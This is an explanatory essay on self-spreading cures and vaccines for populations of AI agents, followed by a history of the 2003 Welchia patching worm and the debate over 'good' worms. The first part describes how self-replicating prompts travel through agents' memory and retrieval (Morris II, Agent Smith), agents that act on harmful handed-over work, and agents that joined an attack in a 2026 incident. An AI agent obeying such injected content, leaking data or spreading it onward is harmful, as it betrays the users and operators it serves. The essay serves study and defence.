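# Self-Spreading Cures and Vaccines for Populations of AI Agents

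## How malicious content spreads between agents, and what a spreading cure would do

A self-spreading cure is protective content, or a protective program, that passes between computers or AI agents along the same routes as the infection it is meant to stop. A self-spreading vaccine travels the same way but reaches its hosts before the infection does. The idea is older than AI agents. In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network) that patched machines against another worm, Blaster. From 2024 on, researchers showed that a text or an image can lead a language-model agent to pass the same text or image to other agents, and other researchers then designed cures meant to spread in the same way.

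### Agents, context, memory and retrieval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, keeps a memory and takes actions with tools, such as sending an email or editing a file. The person or organisation that runs the agent is its operator. At each step, the program puts together the model's context, which contains the operator's instructions, the recent conversation, the task and perhaps some old documents. The model's only other source of information is its training.

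Memory is whatever the program stores outside the context and may put back later. It usually holds far more than the context can fit, so the program has to choose which items to put back, a step called retrieval. A typical system turns each stored item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current message, and picks the items whose numbers are closest to the message's.

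Agents are vulnerable because instructions and reference material reach the model as one stream. An email that an assistant should only consult can contain instructions, and the model sometimes carries them out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. With a single agent, the damage stops there. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) define a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that interact through messages or a shared environment. They argue that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system.

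### Morris II and the path of one email

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a laboratory worm that targeted AI email assistants. They called it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. It uses a self-replicating prompt, which is text or an image that leads a model to repeat the same content in its output and also do something harmful.

Say an attacker writes to Ben. Ben's assistant files every incoming email in a searchable store, so the malicious text is now in its memory, and Ben has not clicked on anything. Some days later Carla sends Ben an ordinary question. The assistant looks for stored emails that resemble Carla's, and the attacker's email is among the closest matches. The program places these emails in the context and asks the model for a draft reply. The model writes the reply, adds private details from Ben's other emails, and copies the malicious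 text to the end. When the reply goes out, Carla's assistant files it, and her store now holds the prompt too. The attacker has done nothing since the first email. (A person who reads drafts before sending them could break the chain here, which is one reason full automation matters so much to this kind of attack.)

In the image version, the assistant chose its next action from the model's output. A doctored picture steered that output towards forwarding the message at once, without waiting for a retrieval.

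For a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, planted the worm in each employee's email store and had a model write drafts. With 20 emails in the context, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and data leak succeeded about 20% of the time when the assistant answered an email or expanded a draft, or about one new assistant for every five emails. Retrieval was less reliable than copying. In one test with a very generous retrieval setting, changing the email's harmless opening lines moved the retrieval rate from 19.5% to 77.1%. In a chain of assistants where retrieval was assumed to succeed, more than 90% of the copies still worked up to the eleventh hop, but the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth.

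The models tested were from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models. The researchers also ran everything on their own software to avoid releasing a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists an uncontrolled outbreak in public email among the things Morris II did not establish. Such an outbreak would need automatic filing of incoming mail, retrieval of that mail, reuse of the output, and output similar enough to the input to carry the prompt along, and removing any one of these would stop the spread.

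Content can spread between agents even without a store that saves everything. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks in which the architecture copies the content from those in which one agent persuades another. In the paper's experiments, agents picked up an idea in conversation, wrote it into memory files that survive a context wipe, and urged it on other agents. The paper describes the risk as real but currently limited. How the content spreads matters for any cure, because keeping a malicious email out of retrieval does nothing about an agent that has already rewritten its own notes.

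### What a cure can mean

People use "cure" and "vaccine" loosely, and three separate properties get mixed up.

One difference between a cure and a vaccine is timing. A cure works on an agent that already carries the malicious content, while a vaccine is given beforehand. Ben's operator would be applying a cure by finding the attacker's email and deleting it from the store. Instructing the assistant earlier to treat emails as information and never as orders would have been a vaccine. Another example of a vaccine is a false memory of having refused an attack, which one group of researchers planted in agents in a simulated laboratory.

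Protections also differ in how they are delivered. An operator can install a protective instruction on Ben's assistant, where it stays. Or Ben's assistant can attach a warning to its outgoing mail, so that Carla's assistant files the warning and later passes it to her contacts. Only the attached warning is self-spreading, and it reaches Carla's assistant whether or not Carla's operator has agreed to it. Formal definitions can leave out this difference. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent vaccine by its target, mechanism, parameters and scope, where the scope is one agent, a group or everyone, but a vaccine for everyone could either spread itself or come from a central update.

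A defender can delete the malicious content, or leave it in place and add a harmless item that retrieval ranks higher. With the second approach, the attacker's email stays in Ben's store but out of the context. Cowpox, a cure image that agents pass to one another, uses the second approach. The malicious content may return once the harmless item drops out of memory. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) makes roughly this criticism of contagious cures, arguing that they suppress the infection superficially and the agents do not really recover. This matters less if the store is small and discards its oldest items, because the malicious item will eventually be discarded and suppression only has to last until then.

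### The spread equation

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs. Each agent had a model, a retrieval module, a record of recent chats and an album of recent images. In each round, half the agents asked questions and half answered. Each questioner retrieved an image from its album and sent it with a question, and its partner saved the image. The researchers put one malicious image into one agent's album, and after 27 to 31 rounds almost all of the million agents were infected.

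Their equation for this process, with *r* for the infected share, is:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

- *r* is the share of agents that carry the malicious content, from 0 to 1.
- *t* is time, counted in chat rounds, and dr/dt is the change in *r* per round.
- β (beta) is the chance that a questioner who carries the content infects a clean answerer in one chat.
- γ (gamma) is the chance that an agent carrying the content loses it in one round.

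The probability that the questioner in a random pair carries the content and the answerer does not is r(1 − r). Multiplying this by β, the chance that the answerer then becomes infected, gives the expected number of new infections per pair. Dividing by two converts this to a share of the population, because there are half as many pairs as agents. In the same round, a share γr of the population recovers. Gu and colleagues also define α as the chance that a carrier misbehaves in a given round. The current infection rate, meaning the share of agents visibly behaving as infected, is therefore αr, which equals r when α is 1.

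In this model, agents recover mostly by forgetting. Each agent's album holds a fixed number of images, so new images push out old ones, eventually including the malicious one. A larger album therefore lowers the recovery rate γ and keeps the agent infected for longer.

β bundles together two events, since the content has to reach the other agent and that agent has to act on it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested the second event alone by handing agents a half-finished piece of work that was already heading towards a prohibited action. On normal tasks the agents did harm in 0–5% of cases. After the handover they did so in 40–95%, and more often than when someone asked them for the same harm directly. So a population can look safe in ordinary use and still have a high β. The study did not show a chain of infections running by itself.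 Nor, as its authors admit, do the reports from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, where about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, settle how the strategy spread.

If β is larger than 2γ, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents carried the infection at the start. Otherwise, the infection dies out.

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, then 2γ/β is 0.25 and the infection settles at 75% of agents. At that level, 7.5% of the population is newly infected each round and another 7.5% recovers. If a cure raises γ to 0.45, then 2γ is 0.9, which exceeds β, and the infection dies out. The decline can still be slow enough to leave the attacker many rounds to act. If the higher recovery rate arrives when 75% of agents are already infected, the equation gives about 13 rounds for the infection to fall to 10% and about 49 rounds for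 it to fall to 1%.

A cure can reach the threshold by raising the recovery rate γ, lowering β, or both. Starting from β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it would just reach the threshold by raising γ to 0.4, lowering β to 0.2, or halving β and doubling γ. Deleting malicious items raises γ, and a vaccine lowers β because fewer exposed agents take up the content. A harmless item that outranks the malicious one can do both, since an agent that stops retrieving the malicious image also stops sending it on.

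Real agents do not pair off at random, and β and γ will not stay constant, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The general shape of the curve seems to hold more widely. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports logistic growth for self-replicating text prompts in decentralised networks, the same S-shaped curve that this equation produces.

### Why let a cure spread by itself?

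Suppose a defender makes a fixed share of agents completely immune and can do nothing for the rest. In the example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the defender would have to immunise 75% of all agents before the infection died out. A defender who controls 10% of agents and immunises them all only reduces the infected share of the population from 75% to 65%.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who controls only a few of the millions of agents on phones and in vehicles. Putting a defence on every agent would cost too much, and the defender cannot change the code of many of them anyway. If the few agents under the defender's control can emit something that the others pass along, the defence is no longer limited to those few.

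Another argument for a spreading cure is speed, and the evidence comes from ordinary computer worms. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant modelled a worm like Code Red, which had about 360,000 machines to infect, and a patch that both removes the worm and closes the hole it came through. With a fixed set of patch servers, about 200,000 machines were infected after seven hours, and the clean-up took about 25 hours. When patched machines passed the patch on to others, infections peaked at around 1,000 and were gone in about five hours. The fixed servers were slower, even though each was very fast, because their total output stayed constant while the worm grew exponentially.

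This result strongly supports distributed delivery but gives weaker support to good worms, because the machines in the model had subscribed to the patch provider and the patch was ready while few of them were infected. The same mathematics applies to both a worm that patches machines uninvited and a file-sharing network whose members all signed up.

Operators can also stop an infection without spreading anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis* grants that a fast infection can spread faster than people can respond manually, but lists measures that work even when nobody understands the malicious content: isolating the affected machines, switching off automatic forwarding, revoking the agents' credentials, and rebuilding their memory. A company that runs all of its own agents can do these things and probably has little need of a self-spreading cure. The case for such a cure is stronger in open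 populations with many operators, but there nobody can recall a cure that turns out to be bad.

### Three risks

A cure that spreads freely will reach agents that were never exposed to the infection, and it can harm them even when it works as designed. It takes up space in their memory and context, and it may change their answers. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* objects that contagious cures make agents' responses more alike and their exchanges less varied. This makes agents less useful when they are meant to bring different views to a problem.

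A cure misfires when, through a fault of its own, it acts on harmless content. Shen and colleagues propose to measure this as an "autoimmunity rate", the rate of false-positive interventions. Even the filter that Cohen and colleagues built against Morris II, which caught every worm in their main test, flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. An operator who finds that rate too high can switch the filter off, but a self-spreading cure also spreads its mistakes to operators who never chose it.

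The third risk is capture, in which an attacker uses the cure or its delivery route for other purposes. Agents that accept protective content from strangers and pass it on could spread a self-replicating prompt in the same way, so an attacker might disguise malicious content as a cure or tamper with a real one. Shared memory makes this worse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that, where agents share a store or synchronise their profiles, a single write can become lasting context for a whole fleet. That reach would help a defender distribute a vaccine, but an attacker who gained write access to the store would have it too.

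## The Welchia worm, which patched machines against Blaster

Welchia, which some antivirus companies called Nachi, spread among Windows computers in August 2003. It was a good worm, a self-spreading program meant to repair the machines it enters. It acted as a cure on machines that already had Blaster and as a vaccine on those that did not, because it tried to close the security hole that Blaster used.

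### From the patch to the second worm

Blaster exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets one computer run a procedure on another. Dacey (2003) dates the main events in *Information Security*, his testimony to Congress for the General Accounting Office. A research group told Microsoft about the flaw on 28 June. Microsoft published a warning and a patch to correct it on 16 July, and nine days later another group released code that exploited the flaw. Blaster appeared on 11 August and reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in 36 hours. It could crash infected machines, and its author had programmed it to flood Microsoft's update site on 16 August. Microsoft prevented the attack by disabling the site's address. Welchia appeared on 18 August.

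The patch had been available for 26 days when Blaster appeared and 33 days when Welchia did. Both worms spread through machines whose owners had not installed it.

### What Welchia did to a machine

The worm went through roughly the same steps on every machine:

1. It searched for computers that were switched on, by sending out pings, which are tiny messages that ask another computer to reply. A post to the North American Network Operators' Group, NANOG's *Increase in traffic to/from DSL subs since August?* (2003), put the output of a single infected machine at more than 500,000 pings an hour.
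2. It broke into the machines it found through Blaster's flaw, or through a second flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. The target then downloaded a copy of the worm from the machine that had attacked it, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*.
3. It looked for Blaster, stopped it if it was running and deleted its file.
4. It tried to download Microsoft's patch. The antivirus company F-Secure counted eight download addresses in the code, for four language versions of Windows XP and Windows 2000.
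5. It restarted the computer so that the patch would take effect.
6. It stopped working once the computer's clock reached 2004. A note in the code, which the worm never displayed, announced this.

The fourth step, patching the machine, was the worm's purpose, but it was unreliable. The worm had patches only for the English, Korean and two Chinese versions of Windows, so a computer running French or German Windows presumably got the worm without the patch. F-Secure warned that patching did not always succeed even on the supported versions. Microsoft said the worm installed the patch improperly, which might leave the machine open to the original flaw and cause trouble when the owner tried to install the real patch. The patch was also missing from the list of installed programs, so an administrator who checked there would have thought the machine was unpatched.

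Microsoft's description mentions only the patch for the flaw that Blaster exploited, so a web server that Welchia had entered through the second flaw would still have been vulnerable to it.

Careful owners ended up repeating the worm's repair, since they could not tell from the outside whether the last intruder was well-meaning. Microsoft told them to delete the record left by the worm's patch, install the official patches and then remove the worm. It also noted that best practice for any compromised computer is a clean installation, because something else may have come in the same way.

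### The outages

Welchia reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which then had about 97,000 users, at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August. According to the Navy's official account, reported by IT World Canada, the worm hit only the unclassified part of the network, and earlier statements that the network had been taken offline were inaccurate. A spokesman for EDS, which ran the network, said that email and access to some shared drives were intermittently delayed, but that individual desktops still worked.

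Other accounts described much worse disruption. Donelan (2003), in *Navy Marine Corps Internet hit*, told fellow network operators on 19 August that the network was too congested for useful work. Two days later the security researcher Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a report that three quarters of it was unusable. Both posts link to the same news article, so they are not independent. Kennedy, in *Navy command engages in info warfare campaign*, wrote that the worm disrupted about two thirds of some 100,000 computers, while Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reported that web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped.

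The official denial that the network was taken offline is convincing. Captain Chris Christopher, the network's staff director, said in Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) that the Navy could have brought the whole network down to fix it but did not want to. The share of workstations affected is harder to determine, because officials said only that "many" were hit, and a desktop that "still works" may have no usable email. EDS also had a reputation to protect, having recently called this the most secure network in government. Tens of thousands of users probably had poor or no service for a day or two. The last repairs took longer, with about 5,000 computers still affected on the morning of 21 August, some of them at remote sites that staff had to visit in person. By 22 August the network was about 95% operational.

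The Department of Veterans Affairs got through Blaster well but had a bad week with Welchia. Its security chief, Bruce Brody, blamed unpatched systems, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms*. CBS News reported that the worm interfered with Kentucky state computers used for vehicle registration, Medicaid and food stamps.

The worm hit Air Canada on the morning of Tuesday 19 August, days after a large power blackout had stopped its flights. It crippled check-in counters and call centres but did not attack the systems that handle flight operations, an airline spokeswoman said in The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. According to a news report copied to NANOG, most flights were delayed by 25 minutes. Avionews' *"Welchia" upsets Air Canada communications* also mentioned cancellations, which the airline's statement did not.

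The State Department's outage came five weeks later, on 23 September. Between noon and 9 p.m., its consular staff could not use the system that checks visa applicants' names against records of criminals and suspected terrorists, so the United States issued no visas anywhere. The first reports, such as CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*, said that a virus had crippled the system itself, and *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* quoted an unnamed spokesperson who placed the worm inside it. Mary Swann, a department spokeswoman, denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. By her account, the worm was on the department's unclassified network in Washington, and the visa checks stopped only because the department had quarantined that network as a precaution. If she was right, the outage resulted from the department's response to finding the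 worm, since it could not assume that an uninvited program was harmless.

Welchia, then, seems to have done more damage to federal agencies than Blaster did. In *Testimony of Norman E. Lorentz*, Lorentz (2003) told Congress on behalf of the White House budget office that civilian agencies had reported about 1,000 computers affected by Blaster, with a modest impact. He did not mention Welchia. The comparison is slightly biased against Welchia, because many agencies had rushed to protect themselves against Blaster in particular.

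### Where the harm came from

Most of the damage came from the search for new machines. A computer sending 500,000 pings an hour sends about 139 a second, which at 92 bytes each is only about 0.1 megabits per second. But five thousand infected computers on one network would send about 500 megabits per second, and would continue for as long as they stayed infected, even if there were no machines left to cure. A post to Educause's security mailing list reported incoming pings approaching 500,000 a second on Abilene, a research network that linked American universities. Only about 3,600 machines, each sending 139 pings a second, could produce that much traffic.

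Many of the pings went to addresses that no computer was using, so local routers (the devices that direct traffic) had to send out their own requests to look for the missing machines. According to another post to the Educause list, this made some routers unstable.

The New Zealand manager of the antivirus company Symantec complained in Scoop that Welchia's traffic was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

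A second cause was the patch download. Welchia had each machine download the patch from Microsoft, so when it spread through an office, many computers requested the same file at about the same time over the same connection. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that this alone could bring a network down, especially at large corporations. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the congestion came from downloads and how much from pings. The download congestion would have been easier to avoid. Each machine could have waited a random time before downloading, for instance, or patched machines could have passed the patch on, as in Shakkottai and Srikant's model.

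The restarts were a smaller problem, or at least left less of a record. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* listed a random reboot among the symptoms. Any unsaved work would have been lost, but there are no figures for how much. The Navy's own repair also restarted PCs, but its help desk warned people beforehand, in a recorded message quoted in Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm*, that they might lose work in progress and should save more often.

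The last cause was that Welchia entered networks that had no Blaster to remove. The worm checked for Blaster only after it had infected a machine, so it spread to vulnerable machines whether or not they had Blaster. No computer on the Navy's new network had caught Blaster, because the network's antivirus software could already detect it. The software could not detect Welchia, which was new, until an update arrived late on Monday, hours after the infection. In Scoop's *W32.Welchia.Worm*, Symantec also reported high rates of infection inside companies that had responded to Blaster by putting up defences at the edge of their networks.

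A vaccine has to enter healthy machines. Welchia's flaw was that it imposed the full burden of the treatment on them, including months of sending pings, whether or not they received the patch.

### The patch the Navy was still testing

When Welchia arrived, the Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch for about a month and planned to install it across the network that week. Christopher told Route Fifty that the Navy had been "erring on the side of caution" because earlier patches had caused problems. He said that, with hindsight, it would have been nice to push the patch out two days earlier.

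One could argue that the Navy was too slow to patch, and that a worm which patches machines without asking is useful when operators are slow. This argument has some merit, because an attacker could have used the same hole during those weeks, and antivirus software that recognised Blaster would have been no more help against a new malicious worm than it was against Welchia.

But the Navy had a reason to wait. Adam Putnam, who chaired the hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Worm and Virus Defense* (2003), observed that patches can have unexpected side effects on other systems, which administrators then have to evaluate. Whether a patch breaks something depends on what else is running on the machine. The Navy could test for this, but Welchia's author, who wrote one program for every vulnerable Windows machine in the world, could not. Lorentz likewise told Congress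 that agencies must test a patch fully before they use it, and that if they cannot install it, they should block the vulnerable entry points in the meantime.

The Navy officials quoted at the time complained about traffic and did not say that the patch had broken anything, so the test may well have been unnecessary in this case. Even so, by overriding the schedule, Welchia could have brought the Navy's protection forward by a few days at most, and it congested the network and left a repair job that was still unfinished on Friday.

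Veterans Affairs is a better example for someone who wants to defend the worm. The department had ordered its offices to install the patch as early as 16 July, and a month later many systems still did not have it. Brody said there was "no excuse". This was neglect, and no careful test was in progress that a worm could interrupt. A worm has no way to tell neglect from caution, though, since both look like an unpatched machine. (There were also cases in between. The Internal Revenue Service had automated tools for testing and installing the patch and still had not finished when Welchia struck.)

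An AI agent whose operator has not yet installed a protective instruction would pose the same problem. The operator may have forgotten, or may still be checking whether it spoils the agent's work, and a vaccine that arrives in a message from another agent cannot distinguish these cases.

### What Welchia achieved

Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reported that Welchia had compromised hundreds of thousands of computers. It is harder to tell how many of these ended up with a working patch, and how many would not have got one otherwise.

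The most useful measurements of Blaster come from a monitor that watched about 16 million unused internet addresses. No computer uses these addresses, so anything that tries to contact them is probably a worm or some other scanner. During Blaster's first hours on 11 August, the number of machines trying to connect doubled about every nine minutes. The count peaked at nearly 15,000 in one hour and about 106,000 in one day. It was falling within eight hours of the outbreak, and halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days.

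The steep part of the decline was therefore over before Welchia existed. Owners had patched or disconnected their machines, and network operators had blocked the traffic. Welchia arrived a week after Blaster, when far fewer machines were infected and the remaining owners were, on the whole, less attentive. The monitor's count rose around 18 August, but this probably does not mean that Blaster was recovering, because Welchia tried to enter machines through the same flaw and the two worms can look alike from outside.

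Blaster was still active a year after Welchia had spread across the internet trying to patch vulnerable machines. In August and September 2004, the monitor recorded Blaster from more than 200,000 different addresses, with up to 4,100 on a single day. That was about 96% below the peak, but still a lot of machines for a year-old worm with a free patch. Most were apparently new cases, since 73% of the small blocks of neighbouring addresses where Blaster turned up in 2004 had not appeared in the first outbreak.

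None of these figures isolates Welchia's contribution. From 18 August onwards, people were also installing the official patch, updating antivirus software and blocking traffic, partly because Welchia had alarmed them. Measuring the worm's share would have required a count of the machines it patched. This was possible in principle, because Microsoft described the unusual traces that the worm's version of the patch left in a computer's records, but the published measurements of Blaster don't include such a count.

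In January 2004 Welchia switched itself off on nearly every machine at once. If it had been suppressing Blaster by repeatedly deleting it from machines it had failed to patch, Blaster should have come back that month. The monitor recorded very little change. But Microsoft released its own tool for removing Blaster on 6 January, which would have reduced infections, so the two effects could have cancelled out. More likely, neither the shutdown nor the tool made much difference to the machines that were still infected. Microsoft reported that its tool had cleaned eight million computers, so many more than the monitor ever recorded that the two must have been counting different populations.

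The self-removal was probably the best-designed part of Welchia. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Van Dussen (2004), a network operator who had followed the worm since August, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by the end of the year, and that the worm removed itself from the rest when they were restarted after 1 January. In *Nachi*, Lewinski (2004) reported that the worm had made up about half of all incoming flows at one internet provider until then. Without the expiry date, Welchia could have stayed active for years, as Blaster did. But four and a half months is a long time to leave a faulty cure running, and the date was the only stopping mechanism that F-Secure described. Owners could trigger the removal early by setting each machine's clock to 2004 and restarting it.

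### The February 2004 variant

About six weeks after the first version expired, a second one, Nachi-B, began to circulate. It entered machines through the same two flaws as the original and two more, according to Ullrich's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, a report for the security training organisation SANS. It patched some versions of Windows against Blaster's flaw and removed files left by MyDoom, another worm. The SANS sensors detected roughly 70,000 additional sources of scanning over two days.

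The new version broke into machines in twice as many ways as the old one so that it could remove one more worm. Like the old version, it searched the whole internet for targets, which had caused most of the trouble in August. Further versions followed, including one that DShield's *port 135 spikes, Lovegate, Welchia.K, Mailbag, Unix Security* recorded as Welchia.K. By then an administrator who saw the familiar pings could not tell which version was sending them, or whether somebody had kept the worm's method of spreading and replaced the repair with something else.

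## Other patching worms and the dispute over releasing them

Welchia's predecessors included Den_Zuko, an early PC virus that removed a rival called Brain and took its place, according to Bontchev (1994) in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* Bransfield (2003), in *The Welchia Worm*, lists Den_Zuko, Cheese and Code Green among the supposedly good worms that ended up causing trouble. Code Green may never have spread, though, since Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, say only that it was written, while they say that Welchia and Anti-Santy were released.

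People were already arguing about such worms when Welchia appeared. Bransfield recounts that shortly after Blaster broke out, someone on the security mailing list Bugtraq asked whether a new worm, or a modified Blaster, could patch the vulnerable machines. One of the first people to reply warned that this would offend many people and break several laws.

Weaver and Ellis doubt that Welchia was well-meant. They say it opened a back door on the machines it entered, and patched them to keep other intruders out and to remove a competitor that made the machines unstable. Attackers commonly patch the hole they used to get in. But Welchia also deleted itself in 2004, an odd feature for a worm meant to collect machines.

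### The case for good worms

Fred Cohen ran the first scientific experiments with computer viruses in 1983 and later became the best-known defender of useful ones. In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he says a benevolent virus is one that people use for good purposes, and adds that good and bad are relative. His usual example is the maintenance virus, which copies itself around a network and does chores that administrators would otherwise handle by hand. Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, gives deleting old files and checking for errors as examples, and quotes Cohen's 1991 complaint that nobody had adequately considered the beneficial uses of viruses.

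Cohen's maintenance virus had built-in limits. As Bontchev describes it, each copy checks whether the machine contains a particular file, which the owner creates to invite the virus in. The copies also count the work they do, and a mechanism kills those that do too little, to keep the population at a useful size. Welchia had no such checks, so Cohen's argument gives it little support.

In *WORM vs. WORM*, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method for turning a captured malicious worm into an anti-worm that disinfects machines carrying the original. The anti-worm keeps part of the original's method of attack, so it targets the same vulnerable machines. This also saves the defender the time needed to write a new worm. In simulations with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, the researchers found anti-worms effective under several ways of spreading, though they also discuss important limitations.

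Both sides agree that many owners don't patch. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) repeats an argument he made in 2003. He thinks a patching worm is a terrible idea, but he grants that patching is in a shambles, that home users in particular neglect it, and that the best existing methods take a lot of pleading and manual labour. He finds the worm's appeal understandable because it replaces a tedious social problem with an interesting technical one.

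### Consent

Schneier thinks it is wrong to patch other people's machines without their consent, whatever the patch does. He also thinks worms are a bad way to distribute software, because the qualities that help them spread make them worse at it. A good distribution system lets people choose options, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and makes it easy to know what is installed where. A worm spreads best when it is small, quiet and hard to stop.

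The best reply came from Dave C, a commenter on the essay, who argued that nobody has a right to run a vulnerable server on a public network, just as nobody has a right to start a fire and keep the fire brigade away. He thought that taking every owner to court would be too much process for a minor nuisance and that cutting off their internet connections would be too harsh, so patching their servers without asking was a reasonable balance. His argument shows that consent has limits, but not that anybody who can write a worm may decide where those limits are. A fire brigade is answerable for the damage it does, while people who write worms are usually anonymous.

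Another reader, Ryan, argued that a good worm only enters machines that a bad worm would have entered anyway, so at worst it makes no difference. Welchia is a counterexample because it congested a Navy network where no computer had caught Blaster. Some owners also have a reason not to update. A developer called Bob wrote that he kept an iMac on an old system because he was trying to reproduce software that ran on it. He said a surprise update would have been a big nuisance.

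Bontchev tried to meet the objection by having the program spread only where an administrator has invited it. In his scheme, a company announces a useful self-replicating program and signs the announcement cryptographically to prove where it came from. An administrator then posts a signed invitation, and the nearest distribution site sends a copy, which proves its identity before installing itself. If the administrator agrees, that copy can pass the program on to other sites that have asked for it.

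This is consensual and keeps some of the benefits of distributed delivery. But it doesn't help owners who never patch, because they won't post invitations either. Weaver and Ellis add that anyone who can install software to admit an authorised worm can instead install a patch-management system, a small program on each machine that receives and applies updates from the administrator. The owner's cooperation therefore removes most of the need for a worm.

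### Control and testing

A worm's author can't predict where it will spread. Bontchev points out that it may even reach a kind of system that didn't exist when the author wrote it, so nobody could have tested it there. If the author later finds a bug, they can't fix the copies that have already spread.

One reply is to confine the worm to machines that a single organisation owns. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests this for defences that automatically patch machines without their owners' knowledge, because the legal and ethical doubts are smaller on a dedicated company or government network. But Weaver and Ellis point out that confinement can fail when a laptop picks up the worm at work and then joins somebody else's private network. If that network uses the same range of internal addresses, a rule that allows the worm to spread within the range would let it attack the wrong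 organisation. Each new copy of the worm would repeat the mistake, whereas a wrong entry in an ordinary scanning tool affects only the machines it lists.

Owning the network doesn't guarantee control of a worm either. In the early 1980s, two researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center wrote a worm that ran shared computations on idle workstations, which they had every right to use. According to Bontchev, the program could not check whether a copy was intact, and worms left running overnight got out of control and crashed machines across the network. He thinks signing the copies would solve this. Checking signatures would detect a damaged copy but not a bug in the original, because the buggy program would have a valid signature.

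The Navy waited because of the objection about testing. In an earlier, fuller essay, Schneier says that even in an average office, well-meaning administrators have found that code that patches one machine fails on another, sometimes with results worse than any outside attack. Weaver and Ellis also note that if a critical machine still works despite an infection, restarting it to apply a patch may do more harm than leaving the infection alone.

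Asking permission first can also be dangerous. Bontchev imagines a virus that requests permission on a hospital computer when nobody is there to answer, just as a program for a patient's life-critical equipment has to start.

Brad Templeton, another of Schneier's readers, suggested a "red flag" worm that finds vulnerable machines and only displays a warning directing the user to the software maker's official patch. The user then decides whether and when to install it. This answers most of the objection about testing, because nothing on the machine changes except the message. It answers the objection about control less well. Another reader pointed out that a program is only a worm if it uses the machine to spread, so even a red flag worm would have to use each machine for a while.

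### Traffic and imitation

Weaver wrote that the Navy outage should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. A defender could reply that Welchia was just badly made. Weaver and Ellis themselves blame a faulty scanner for Welchia's flood of pings, and say that Blaster's scanning rate was low. A better worm could search more slowly and waste fewer attempts.

A worm that limits its traffic to avoid congestion spreads more slowly. Slammer, which fitted into a single network packet, congested networks by sending copies as fast as it could. Weaver and Ellis argue that an anti-Slammer worm released at the same time would have been just as disruptive while it spread, and that one which slowed down for congestion would have lost to a rival that did not. The reply about better engineering therefore works for a worm that patches machines before any attack, when there is time to spread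 slowly, but is much weaker for a worm released as a counter-attack.

Bontchev also warns that an attacker could add malicious code to a good worm and use it to reach a practically unlimited number of computers. Several of Schneier's readers worried that if antivirus programs learned to let good worms through, attackers would imitate whatever marked them as good. Bontchev's answer is again a digital signature, which a modified copy could not reproduce. But signatures protect only machines that check them, and a machine that a worm enters through a security hole doesn't.

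Imitation seems a smaller worry for a counter-attack like that of Castaneda and colleagues. Their method starts from the attacker's own worm, so other attackers would learn little about breaking in if the result were released.

### The race between two worms

Suppose a malicious worm and a patching worm enter machines through the same hole, and each copy finds new targets at the same rate. Whichever worm arrives first closes the hole, so neither can displace the other. Let *s* be the share of vulnerable machines that neither worm has reached, *b* the share with the malicious worm, *w* the share with the patching worm, and *k* the rate at which each copy finds targets. Then:

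db/dt = kbs

dw/dt = kws

Both worms grow by the same percentage, so the ratio of *b* to *w* never changes. If the malicious worm has doubled ten times, from one machine to 1,024, when somebody releases the patching worm from a single machine, the ratio is still 1,024 to 1 when the vulnerable machines run out. The patching worm ends with about 1 machine in 1,025, or 0.1%. It would get half of them if it started from 1,024 machines.

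Weaver and Ellis simulated this kind of race with 300,000 vulnerable machines, where each infected machine tried 200 addresses a second. They released the patching worm from a single source once the malicious one had infected 30 machines (0.01%). In the median of 100 runs, the patching worm saved less than 3% of the machines, close to the 1 in 31 expected from the starting ratio. When they waited until the malicious worm had infected 0.1% or more, the patching worm had a negligible effect. Weaver and Ellis expect the patching worm to save half the machines if both worms start together.

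At those settings the infection doubles about every 50 seconds at first, so it takes about four minutes to reach 30 machines. Nobody could write and test a worm in that time, so the defender would need one prepared in advance and a detector that released it automatically. The best detectors Weaver and Ellis knew of raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day.

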